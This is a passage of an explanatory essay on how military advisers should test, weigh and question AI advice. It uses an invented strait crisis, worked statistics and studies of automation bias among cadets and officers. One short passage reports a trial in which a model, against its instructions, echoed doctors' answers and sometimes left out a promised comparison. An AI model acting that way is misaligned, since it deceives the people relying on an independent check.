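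2. Ask whether the training data supports the conclusions. Who collected the data, when does it end, and could the adversary have planted some of it? A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may fail in Germany, and a model that learned about naval crises mainly from English-language books about the Cold War may fail in the strait. Companies seldom disclose what their language models learned from, so the staff often can't answer. In that case they should use only those statements that they can check against a source of their own.
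3. Test the people and the model together. CSET warns that language models present false information confidently and invent justifications for it, and that they can make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. The officers who will use the model should work through a practice crisis in which somebody has planted an error, so that the staff can see who catches it. The practice should be tiring and short of time, since CSET expects stress to make biases worse. It should also show whether an easy tool tempts the staff to skip work they would otherwise have done.
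4. Decide when officers may use the model, and repeat the tests. CSET recommends setting conditions in advance, according to the context and the level of risk, and certifying units again at regular intervals. It also wants a designated officer to record the system's flaws and the users' mistakes. A new version of the model needs new tests, and so does a new set of instructions, because both can change the advice.

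For a decision about war, the second check rules out nearly any forecast of whether a particular government will fight. Probasco and colleagues note that even for campaigns and battles, few simulation models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated. The staff would probably divide the work along much the same lines as the chief's four questions.

Test questions should also be specific enough for the model to fail them. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether he should attack Persia. The oracle told him he would destroy a great empire, and the prophecy held even though the empire he destroyed was his own. A model's warning of "a significant risk of escalation" is similarly hard to prove wrong, because it can be defended whether or not the crisis escalates.

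### Forty runs on the strait

Suppose the staff want to know how far to trust a model's answer to the prime minister's question about escorting merchant ships. (The figures are again invented.) They write two versions of the question with the same facts, options and aim. The first version begins with the seized tankers and the second with the shortage of frigates. Two officers who don't know the purpose of the test read both versions and agree that the two mean the same thing. The staff then put each version to the model 20 times, starting a new session each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The model recommends escorts in 16 of the 20 runs of the first version and 9 of the 20 runs of the second.

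Could the difference be luck? If the wording made no difference, the 25 recommendations for escorts would have fallen at random among the 40 runs. The probability that chance alone would put 16 or more of them in either group of 20 is

$$2\sum_{k=16}^{20}\frac{\binom{25}{k}\binom{15}{20-k}}{\binom{40}{20}} \approx 0.048$$

or about one in twenty. That is fair evidence that the wording matters, but not overwhelming. The size of the effect is much less certain, since a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to about 58 percentage points.

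The chief may conclude that a single answer from this model is worth very little on this question. If two of her officers each asked it once, using different versions, they would come back with conflicting advice more often than not:

$$0.80 \times 0.55 + 0.20 \times 0.45 = 0.53$$

She may also conclude that her staff should not report "the model recommends escorts" to anyone without saying how they asked.

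Although 25 of the 40 runs favoured escorting, she cannot conclude that it has a 62.5 per cent chance of being right. That figure describes the model's output under two wordings her staff wrote, and a third wording might have changed it. The runs also all come from the same model, so they will tend to share its mistakes. A majority among them therefore carries much less weight than a majority among officers who reached their views separately.

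The test also doesn't show which wording is better. The first version's steadier answers are not a good reason to adopt it, and neither is the chief's existing preference for escorts. The test doesn't show that the model leans towards escalation, because nobody has established that escorting ships is more escalatory than leaving them unprotected, which might encourage more seizures. Even if all 40 runs had recommended escorts, she would know only that the model was consistent on this question, not whether it was right.

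More runs of the same two versions would narrow the interval slowly, since halving its width would take about four times as many runs. The staff would learn more from ten versions with four runs each, because they most need to know how much the answer varies with the wording. Some versions should add a deadline, and some should replace the coastal state with a friendly state.

The staff should also read the reasons given in the answers. Suppose most of the 11 answers against escorts in the second version mention that one pair of frigates can protect only eight of the twelve ships that sail each week, while the answers in favour hardly mention it. That fact was in both versions, but the model gave it more weight when it came first. The staff would then know to ask the prime minister whether protecting eight of the twelve ships would be good enough, which more runs of the model can't settle.

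## Combining the adviser's view with the machine's

Suppose the staff have tested a model and decided to use it only to estimate how many days the coastal state would need to deploy enough missiles and mines to close the strait. In this invented example, the model estimates 30 days and the chief of defence estimates 40. She has to give the prime minister one estimate and a range around it. How good they are depends on which estimate came first, what the model showed her besides a number, how uncertain each estimate was, and how she combines them.

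### Who judges first

If the chief reads the model's answer before forming her own, she may settle on 33 and never learn that she would have said 40. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure one hears. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists either saw the AI's findings from the start or saw them only after making a provisional decision. Everett and colleagues cite that study as evidence that clinicians anchor on an AI's opinion when they see it first.

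Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's reduces the AI's influence but does not remove it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) judged each case alone, then saw an AI's estimate and judged again. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not doing so would improve their answer, and ended up giving it almost as much weight as their own. The AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure, which a chief of defence can expect in a crisis.

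People can also find it hard to give up their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, after allowing for which of them was right. Someone with an even chance of switching at confidence 3 would switch only about a quarter of the time at confidence 5. Other studies have had mixed results. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, yet clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. So nobody can predict whether the chief will keep her 40 or abandon it.

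If the chief doesn't write down her view before seeing the model's, her staff can never find out how her errors relate to the model's, which they need to know to combine the two. The trial by Everett and colleagues gives no reason to expect that writing first will improve her answer that day, since doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well as those who answered first. Writing first probably adds little time. Doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, and that difference could be due to chance.

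The model has to answer independently too. In the same trial, the model tended to repeat the doctors' answers once it had seen them, despite its instructions, and in 10 per cent of those cases it left out the promised comparison of the two views. An instruction in the prompt is a weak safeguard, so it would be safer for a second officer who does not know the chief's estimate to ask the model in a new session.

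### What the AI should show the adviser

The model can give the adviser the main evidence, a list of options, a recommendation, or criticism of her own draft. The most informative comparison is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A second AI had already checked each sentence by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this work and focused on the 280 sentences where the checking AI's confidence was lowest and its verdict was right only about 60 per cent of the time.

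People who saw only the search results and quotations, and not the AI's verdict, were right 79 per cent of the time when that verdict was right, compared with 71 per cent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent without help, so the help did no harm. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86 per cent of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The full explanation made people trust the AI more but did not clearly improve their decisions overall. Showing people an argument for each verdict neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments.

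For the deployment question, this favours showing the chief the satellite dates, the rail movements and the records of past exercises before she sees the 30. But she may benefit less than the people in the experiment did. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of people again, after they had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with its verdict and confidence made them perform worse. The help that works best for a new staff officer may therefore need to change within a year.

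A list of options has a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it had not. The study describes this as over-reliance, which seems harsh, since people did no worse on the AI's errors than they would have alone. Still, the list helped mainly when the AI was already right. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

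*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses the term "hypothesis-driven support" for AI that helps a person refine a judgement without offering its own. Criticism of a draft is one example, and it suits an adviser because she has already committed to a judgement and can check each objection. There is little evidence that it works, though. Everett and colleagues had their model criticise the doctors, but it also gave its own diagnoses, so we can't tell which helped. A model asked for objections will find some in any draft, so the chief should ask which objection, if true, would change her estimate by more than a week.

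An adviser could reasonably start with her own estimate, then look at the evidence, then at the model's figure, and end with criticism. No experiment has tested this whole sequence on military advisers.

### How to state confidence

The chief needs to know when to prefer the model's answer to her own, and calibration alone is not enough to show this. Suppose a model forecasts each evening which of four things the coastal state's boats will do the next day, and is right on 66 days out of 100. If it gives every forecast 66 per cent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her pick out the 34 days it gets wrong. A second, equally well calibrated model is also right on 66 days, but it gives 90 per cent confidence to 60 of its forecasts, of which 54 are right, and 30 per cent to the other 40, of which 12 are right. A duty officer who is right 55 per cent of the time, on easy and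 hard days alike, can follow the second model on the 60 days and her own judgement on the 40. She will then be right on 54 + 22 = 76 days.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The second model in the example scores about 0.82.

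They tested the idea on 110 people, who watched coloured dots moving on a screen for three seconds and then named the most common of four colours. Each person answered, said how confident they were, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their response.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before | People's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
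| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy held fixed, more informative confidence raised the joint result by 11 points. The AI in the last row was wrong almost half the time, but its confidence showed when it was wrong. More surprisingly, it helped people as much as the best of the others and more than the three whose confidence was less informative.

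Counting dots is very different from advising a prime minister. The participants were also told the right answer after each of their 100 trials, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence, and advisers rarely get such feedback. The researchers set the AI's confidence themselves, but Li and Steyvers say that getting a trustworthy confidence figure from a language model is still an open problem.

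Jain and colleagues got a usable figure by running their checking AI 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. They accepted the AI's majority answer when that share was above 62 per cent and otherwise used the majority vote of several people. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when the people could also see the AI's evidence. People judged only about one sentence in seven. This worked because the researchers could use the right answers to check that high agreement went with high accuracy. The chief's staff cannot make that check for the 25 runs out of 40 that favoured escorts.

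The chief should also decide whether her own answer is "I don't know" before she reads the model's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in experiments that people with AI advice were less willing to withhold an answer, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to override the AI, but they remained less willing to say "I don't know" than without AI. When a minister asks whether a foreign government would open fire, "I don't know" may be the most accurate answer an adviser can give.

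### When a weaker adviser still improves the estimate

In past exercises, the model's estimates of deployment times have typically been off by about 10 days and the chief's by about 15. Ignoring her estimate can be a mistake, and so can taking the midpoint of the two out of courtesy.

Write *s*ₐ for the spread (standard deviation) of the AI's errors, *s*ₕ for the spread of hers, and *r* for their error correlation, the degree to which the two are wrong in the same cases and in the same direction. If her estimate gets weight *w* and the AI's gets 1 − *w*, the squared spread of the combined error is

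$$V(w) = w^2 s_h^2 + (1-w)^2 s_a^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_h s_a$$

Start by trusting the AI completely, at *w* = 0, and shift a little weight to the chief. The slope of *V* at that point is

$$V'(0) = 2 s_a\,(r s_h - s_a)$$

The shift reduces the error only if the slope is negative, which requires

$$r < \frac{s_a}{s_h}$$

For the strait, the limit is 10/15, or about 0.67. If *r* = 0.3, when the AI is 10 days too high, the chief is on average 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 days too high, so moving the estimate towards hers brings it closer to the truth. If *r* = 0.8, she is on average 12 days too high in those cases, so moving towards her estimate makes the error larger.

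Setting the slope of *V* to zero gives the best weight. With *r* = 0.3,

$$w^* = \frac{s_a^2 - r s_a s_h}{s_a^2 + s_h^2 - 2 r s_a s_h} = \frac{100 - 45}{100 + 225 - 90} \approx 0.23$$

The combined estimate is 30 + 0.23 × 10, or about 32 days, with an error spread of about 9.3 days. Averaging the two estimates equally would give 35 days with a spread of about 10.2 days, which is worse than using the AI alone.

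| Error correlation *r* | Best weight on the chief | Error at the best weight | Error of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 days | 9.0 days |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 days | 10.2 days |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 days | 10.9 days |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10.0 days | 11.9 days |

At *r* = 0.8 the formula gives her estimate a negative weight, which would move the combined estimate away from hers. The algebra is sound, but using a negative weight would be reckless because the result depends on knowing *r* very accurately, so the staff should set the weight to zero.

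The derivation assumes that both estimates are unbiased, meaning neither is too high or too low on average, and that the staff know the two spreads and the correlation. If the AI usually overestimates by 5 days, the combined estimate will be nearly 4 days too high unless the staff subtract the 5 first. The correlation, *r*, is harder to know. Suppose the staff have 20 past deployments for which both the chief and the model made estimates, and *r* comes out at 0.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about −0.16 to 0.66, so the data barely rule out giving the chief no weight at all. The coastal state may also practise deploying faster, in which case the old spreads would no longer apply.

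The exact weight matters little when *r* is low. At *r* = 0.3, any weight on the chief up to about 0.47 beats the AI alone. People who merge the estimates in their heads might therefore do fairly well. In the forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants' final forecasts reflected a weight of about 0.65 on advice from an "enterprise" AI, with a wide margin of error, and so about 0.35 on their own first view. The weight on advice from a human expert was 0.55. A weight of 0.35 on the chief would yield an error of 9.5 days at *r* = 0.3, which is close to the best possible. At *r* = 0.8 the error would be 11.2 days, which is worse than the AI alone.

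So accuracy alone cannot determine how much weight the adviser's view should get. Campagner and colleagues also cite a theoretical result showing that a rule for combining a person's judgment with an AI's cannot in general outperform both if it uses only their overall accuracy.

### How independence gets lost

If an adviser reads the AI's answer before making her own estimate, the correlation between their errors, *r*, rises. Suppose the chief would have said 40 days, but sees the model's estimate of 30 and writes down 35, and suppose she always moves halfway like this. Her estimates become more accurate, with the spread of her errors falling from 15 days to about 10.2, but *r* rises from 0.3 to 0.71, so she tells her staff less that they didn't already know.

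If the staff treat the two estimates as independent, they will give them nearly equal weight and arrive at about 32 days, which happens to be almost exactly the best combined estimate. But they will have counted the AI's evidence twice, so they will think the error spread is about 7 days when it is really 9.3. The prime minister will hear that two sources agree and be more certain than he should be. If the adviser had moved all the way to 30 days, *r* would be 1 and her estimate would add nothing.

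Even a chief who writes down a view before seeing the model's will share some errors with it, because both have learned from the same books and newspapers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts on the site Metaculus with those of three language models. Human forecasters tended to err on the same broad topics as the models even before ChatGPT appeared, but the study compared only five topics, so this is at most a hint. Spiro found no clear sign that the forecasters picked up further errors from the models afterwards, though his test would probably have missed a small effect.

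Asking several models looks like an easy way to get independent opinions. If *k* models have equal error spreads and an average correlation *r* between their errors, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

On 568 questions that had since resolved, Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that figure above 1.3. If three models were each off by 10 days, averaging them would reduce the error to 9.2 days, compared with 5.8 days if their errors were independent.

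The 0.77 correlation probably overstates the problem. Spiro measures each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. He compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, which may have measured them differently. The models are also old now.

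However, newer models may not be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

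Choosing models from different families does not reliably make their errors independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that two models from different families had more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family. Training the same model again from a different random start helps even less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), doing so added the equivalent of only about a tenth of an independent judge.

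Other evidence suggests that one model has more chance of catching another's mistakes. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' successes and failures on 500 everyday calculations. Asking a second model costs little, so the staff may as well do it, provided that they measure how often the two err together and don't report agreement among three models as three independent confirmations.

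### Exchanging information as well as estimates

The best weight of 0.23 is an average over many occasions. Suppose this time the chief's 40 is based on a spy's report that half the missile crews are away on a training course. Her estimate may then deserve much more weight than 0.23. She should tell the staff about the report, and if secrecy rules allow, they should give the information to the model and ask for a new estimate. If her 40 is based only on satellite pictures that the model has already used, she has less to add than her confidence suggests.

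Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a way to measure this. Let *D* be the decisions one party already makes, *V* some further information, and *R* the best average result that a perfectly rational person could get from what is in the brackets. Then

$$\text{added value of } V = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

If *D* is the chief's past estimates and *V* is the model's, the difference shows how much the model's estimates could add to hers. Swapping *D* and *V* shows how much hers could add to the model's. Both formulas require a record of past cases with known outcomes.

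Their experiment asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs that were about equally accurate. One AI used only the four facts that people could understand, such as the year of building. The other also used two facts that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. The second AI reduced people's errors slightly more, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. An ordinary explanation, which showed how much each fact had moved the AI's price, did no better than none (5.9 against 6.0 points with the second AI). When the explanation also highlighted information that the AI had and the person lacked, the reduction was 6.9 points. The gains are small, and the researchers designed the task so that the AI would have information people lacked, but the results suggest that a model should draw the chief's attention to whatever is missing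 from her draft.

People can fail to use much of the information an AI gives them. Guo and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment on spotting faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the useful information available, and people's own judgements contained about 15 per cent. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30 per cent.

### What cannot be averaged

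All these methods assume that both estimates are of something with a true answer. The day on which the coastal state will be ready to close the strait has one, but there is no true answer to how much danger a frigate's crew should accept to protect a tanker. If the chief would accept a 5 per cent chance of losing a ship and a model's plan implies 15 per cent, averaging them gives 10 per cent, a level of risk that nobody has judged to be right. She also cannot average a rule against firing on boats with fishermen aboard and a plan that breaks it.

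Two options often cannot be sensibly averaged. If one recommendation is to send four frigates and the other is to send none, sending two may be enough to provoke an attack but too few to protect the convoys. Compromise is even harder when the recommendations serve different aims. If the chief wants to keep oil moving and the model has ranked the options by how well they punish the coastal state, a compromise between their recommendations may achieve neither aim.

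Ferrario and colleagues object more broadly to judging a person and an AI by whether they are more accurate together than apart. A pair can pass that test and still perform poorly if each was even worse alone. The test also can't be applied until the outcome is known, and it doesn't measure accountability or the time and effort the collaboration takes.

Even a yes-or-no warning of an attack requires a rule for combining the two views. The staff could raise the alarm when either the chief or the model expects an attack, or only when both do. Campagner and colleagues show that the second rule can be more accurate when attacks are rare, because it reduces false alarms. But a missed attack may kill a hundred people, while a false alarm may only disrupt a night's sleep, so a government may prefer the first rule even when it is less accurate.

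The prime minister faces a similar choice with the deployment estimate. The chief can tell him that the coastal state will probably need about 32 days, give or take 9. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, his own ships must be in place by day 26 if he will accept a one-in-four chance that the coastal state is ready first. If he will accept only a one-in-ten chance, they must be in place by day 20, and two of the frigates will have to leave the dockyard with their repairs unfinished.

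## Deciding when to accept, question or reject the output

Suppose the prime minister leans towards escorting the ships, and the chief of defence's staff ask their planning software how to do it. (The output is invented, like the rest of the strait case.) It returns half a page that reads well. Under its plan, one pair of frigates escorts two convoys a week and spends twelve hours refuelling in the neutral neighbour's port after each one. The software rates the risk that the coastal state will fire on a convoy as "low", because that state's boats met foreign warships 14 times last year and never fired. The chief has until tomorrow's briefing to accept, question or reject the output.

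### What an expert notices

Suppose an AI system's half-page summary recommends a plan that depends on a neighbouring country letting warships refuel even after fighting starts, but doesn't mention this. An expert can find such an assumption by working backwards from the conclusion and asking what would have to be true for it to hold. Staff can test how much the assumption matters by telling the software that the port is closed. If the plan no longer works, then before the briefing someone should ask the neighbouring government whether it would allow the refuelling.

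Missing information is harder to spot, because nothing on the page marks the gap. The chief would want to know whether any of the 14 encounters involved an escort, and how close the boats came. Even at face value, 14 quiet encounters are poor support for the word "low". If the chance of firing is *q* each time, independently, the chance of 14 quiet encounters in a row is (1 − *q*)¹⁴. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

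$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/14} \approx 0.19$$

so the record is compatible with a risk of nearly one in five per encounter. At that rate, a month of eight convoys would have about an 82 per cent chance of at least one shooting. The real risk may well be far smaller, but 14 encounters can't show that it is.

The refuelling stops are feasible only in theory, because the port has a single fuel berth and ferries occupy it every morning. A frigate that arrives at dawn has to wait outside until the afternoon. The chief may never have been to the port. Her expertise may be knowing that port timings are usually optimistic and which captain to ring about this port.

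Finally, all 14 encounters took place before the coastal state had seized any tankers, so the software is extending a pattern from a calmer year. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* lists overfitting among the risks of using AI for planning. An overfitted model matches its past examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The article also warns that such models leave out moral, human and contextual factors. An expert is supposed to notice when a case no longer resembles the old ones, but she can miss this too, especially in a field where she has seen few cases. One warning sign is that neither she nor the software can provide three comparable cases and their outcomes.

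### Questions to put to an output

The four questions in the earlier table helped the chief decide who should do each task, but judging a finished output requires different questions. It makes sense to start with the quickest, since an early answer may make the rest unnecessary.

1. **What would we do differently if this were wrong?** If the answer is nothing, the chief should spend her time on something else.
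2. **Can somebody check it before we act?** A staff officer can redo the convoy arithmetic by hand in ten minutes. If it's right, she can accept that part and stop there.
3. **What has to be true for it to hold?** The staff list the assumptions, change the shakiest one and run the software again.
4. **What would I expect to see here that is missing?** It could be evidence against the conclusion, an option nobody listed or an ally nobody consulted.
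5. **Who has to carry it out, and have they said they can?** The captains and the harbourmaster are better sources on this than the software.
6. **Which past cases is it like, and what has changed since?** If nobody can answer, the chief should treat any forecast in the output as a guess, and her own forecast too.

The chief can reach different verdicts on different parts of one output. She can accept the arithmetic, because a person has checked it. She should question the refuelling plan, since two telephone calls would settle it. She should reject the "low" rating, because 14 encounters are too few to support it and no answer available by tomorrow would change that. Rejecting the rating leaves her with the wide range she had before, not with evidence that the risk is high, and she should tell the prime minister so.

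Like the duty officer with her forecasts, the adviser should be able to give her reason for overruling the software. A feeling that something is wrong justifies another half-hour of checking, and when the output is a plan, the checking often finds a specific fault.

These questions are most useful while the plan is still a draft. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete. The article is about combat, where the human may have only seconds. A chief of defence usually has longer, but if she first sees the plan an hour before the briefing, she faces much the same problem.

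No experiment has tested this sequence on military advisers. Researchers have studied how military personnel treat AI advice on simpler matters, and the results are less worrying than the literature on automation bias would suggest.

### Cadets who could see the aircraft for themselves

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether they were friendly or hostile. The cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, taken from an earlier survey in nine countries.

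In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture. Cadets in these rounds switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). But those totals include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 870 trials in which the AI was wrong, and estimated the chance of following the wrong advice at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These rates are about twice as high because the AI was wrong about half the time. A commander who wants to know how often people will follow the AI when it is wrong needs these higher rates.

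The figures for algorithm aversion are almost identical, at 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, but they probably don't measure aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the AI only if they switched to its answer, and counted everyone else who received correct advice as averse. A cadet who correctly answered "hostile", saw that the AI had given the same answer and kept hers was therefore counted as averse.

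The published counts make it implausible that all 229 trials the researchers coded as aversion were real rejections. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, came with right advice. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets must have misidentified the aircraft at first in nearly nine out of ten of those 258 trials, yet they had been right 77 per cent of the time in the practice rounds.

So the study doesn't show that cadets and the public reject good advice equally often, or that aversion is more common than automation bias, although Kahn and colleagues draw both conclusions. They concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

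The cadets may have been better at taking good advice. If both groups were as accurate in these trials as in practice, the cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of 258 trials and accepted the AI's correction in 29, or about half. The public would have started with a wrong answer in about 382 of 796 trials and accepted the correction in 78, or about a fifth. This is a rough reconstruction, because the practice rounds had no time limit and people probably did worse under time pressure.

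The result on wrong advice is more reliable, though differences in skill at the task may explain part of it. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and people who can't interpret the picture have little reason to reject advice about it. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the two groups also differed in ways that are harder to adjust for. The cadets were the 45 per cent of their course who volunteered, and they took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI.

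Kahn and colleagues were encouraged that cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. For the public, the rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Paying attention to testing didn't help the cadets in this experiment, because the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often. Real testing is usually some evidence of reliability, but a military adviser who hears that a model has passed its tests should still ask what the tests covered.

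The experiment also covers only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. It doesn't cover errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. Omissions may matter more to a chief of defence, because she has nothing to reject when the output leaves out an option.

### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

A much larger study used a setting closer to war. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause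 high collateral damage.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp AI output so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence. He also cautions that his findings come from a single study.

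Both terms mean something different here from what they meant at West Point. The project's web page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, says the researchers wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer more to AI or to human analysts. Finding no automation bias therefore means only that people didn't favour the AI over the analysts. They may still have approved bad strikes recommended by both. Approving fewer strikes when an AI recommends them is an error only if the strikes were justified, which a comparison of approval rates can't show.

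The effect of adding detail is just as ambiguous. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features led to more thoughtful evaluation. That may be right, but in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, a fuller explanation mainly made people more trusting. An adviser should find out whether the extra detail is something she can check, such as the date of a photograph, or only more text.

Reports from Gaza seem to contradict the experiment. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes conflicting accounts of Lavender, the Israeli targeting software. Intelligence sources cited by newspapers alleged that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation before approving it. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

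The allegation and the experiment's findings could both be right. Volunteers in a study don't have more targets waiting or a superior who wants the list finished by evening. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can call for personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the orders would cause the damage, and testing individual soldiers for bias would not reveal the problem.

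### What war-college officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to the people who advise presidents than cadets and targeting staff are. Many had decades of service, and the armed forces pick their generals and admirals from this group. In October 2023, he showed each officer nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, and the officers rated their trust in the technology after each one. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

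| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of the lowest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of partial human control | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

It made no significant difference whether the AI operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia had also adopted it. The officers' average trust was above the midpoint for nearly every feature, so they were not hostile to AI in general. But one officer plainly expressed algorithm aversion, writing, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

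The officers Lushenko surveyed rated technology that an army uses in battle. No one in the scenario is advising a leader, but Lushenko presents these results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic deliberation. He argues that officers apply similar standards at every level of war, which is possible, and suggests that scholars who disagree could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

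The descriptions also included how many civilians had died and how far the technology had helped the mission. The officers' task was therefore much easier than that of an adviser, who has to decide whether to trust an output before anyone knows its consequences. A general staff can still learn from the survey what senior officers will ask about, and reliability mattered much less to them than civilian deaths.

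### Why the results differ

A smaller Australian experiment produced a different result again. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 officer cadets film clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a remote weapon and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from an object-recognition AI, and some of these labels were incorrect. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers think the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves.

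| Study | What people could see for themselves | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | The aircraft | Switching to a wrong answer | Cadets did so less than the public |
| Dobos and colleagues | The stranger and what he or she carried | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | The AI's labels had no detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | A report from an AI or a human | Approval of strikes | Lower for the AI, unless the report had more detail |
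| Lushenko | A description of the AI and its results | Stated trust | Fell most with civilian deaths |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the measures are compared, because one person could show all of these patterns at once. The results probably also depend on what people could see. When the aircraft or the stranger was on the screen, people mostly relied on their own view. When they had only a report, its source influenced them until they had enough detail to judge the content. This explanation fits all three experiments, but nobody has tested it by varying what people can see within a single study.

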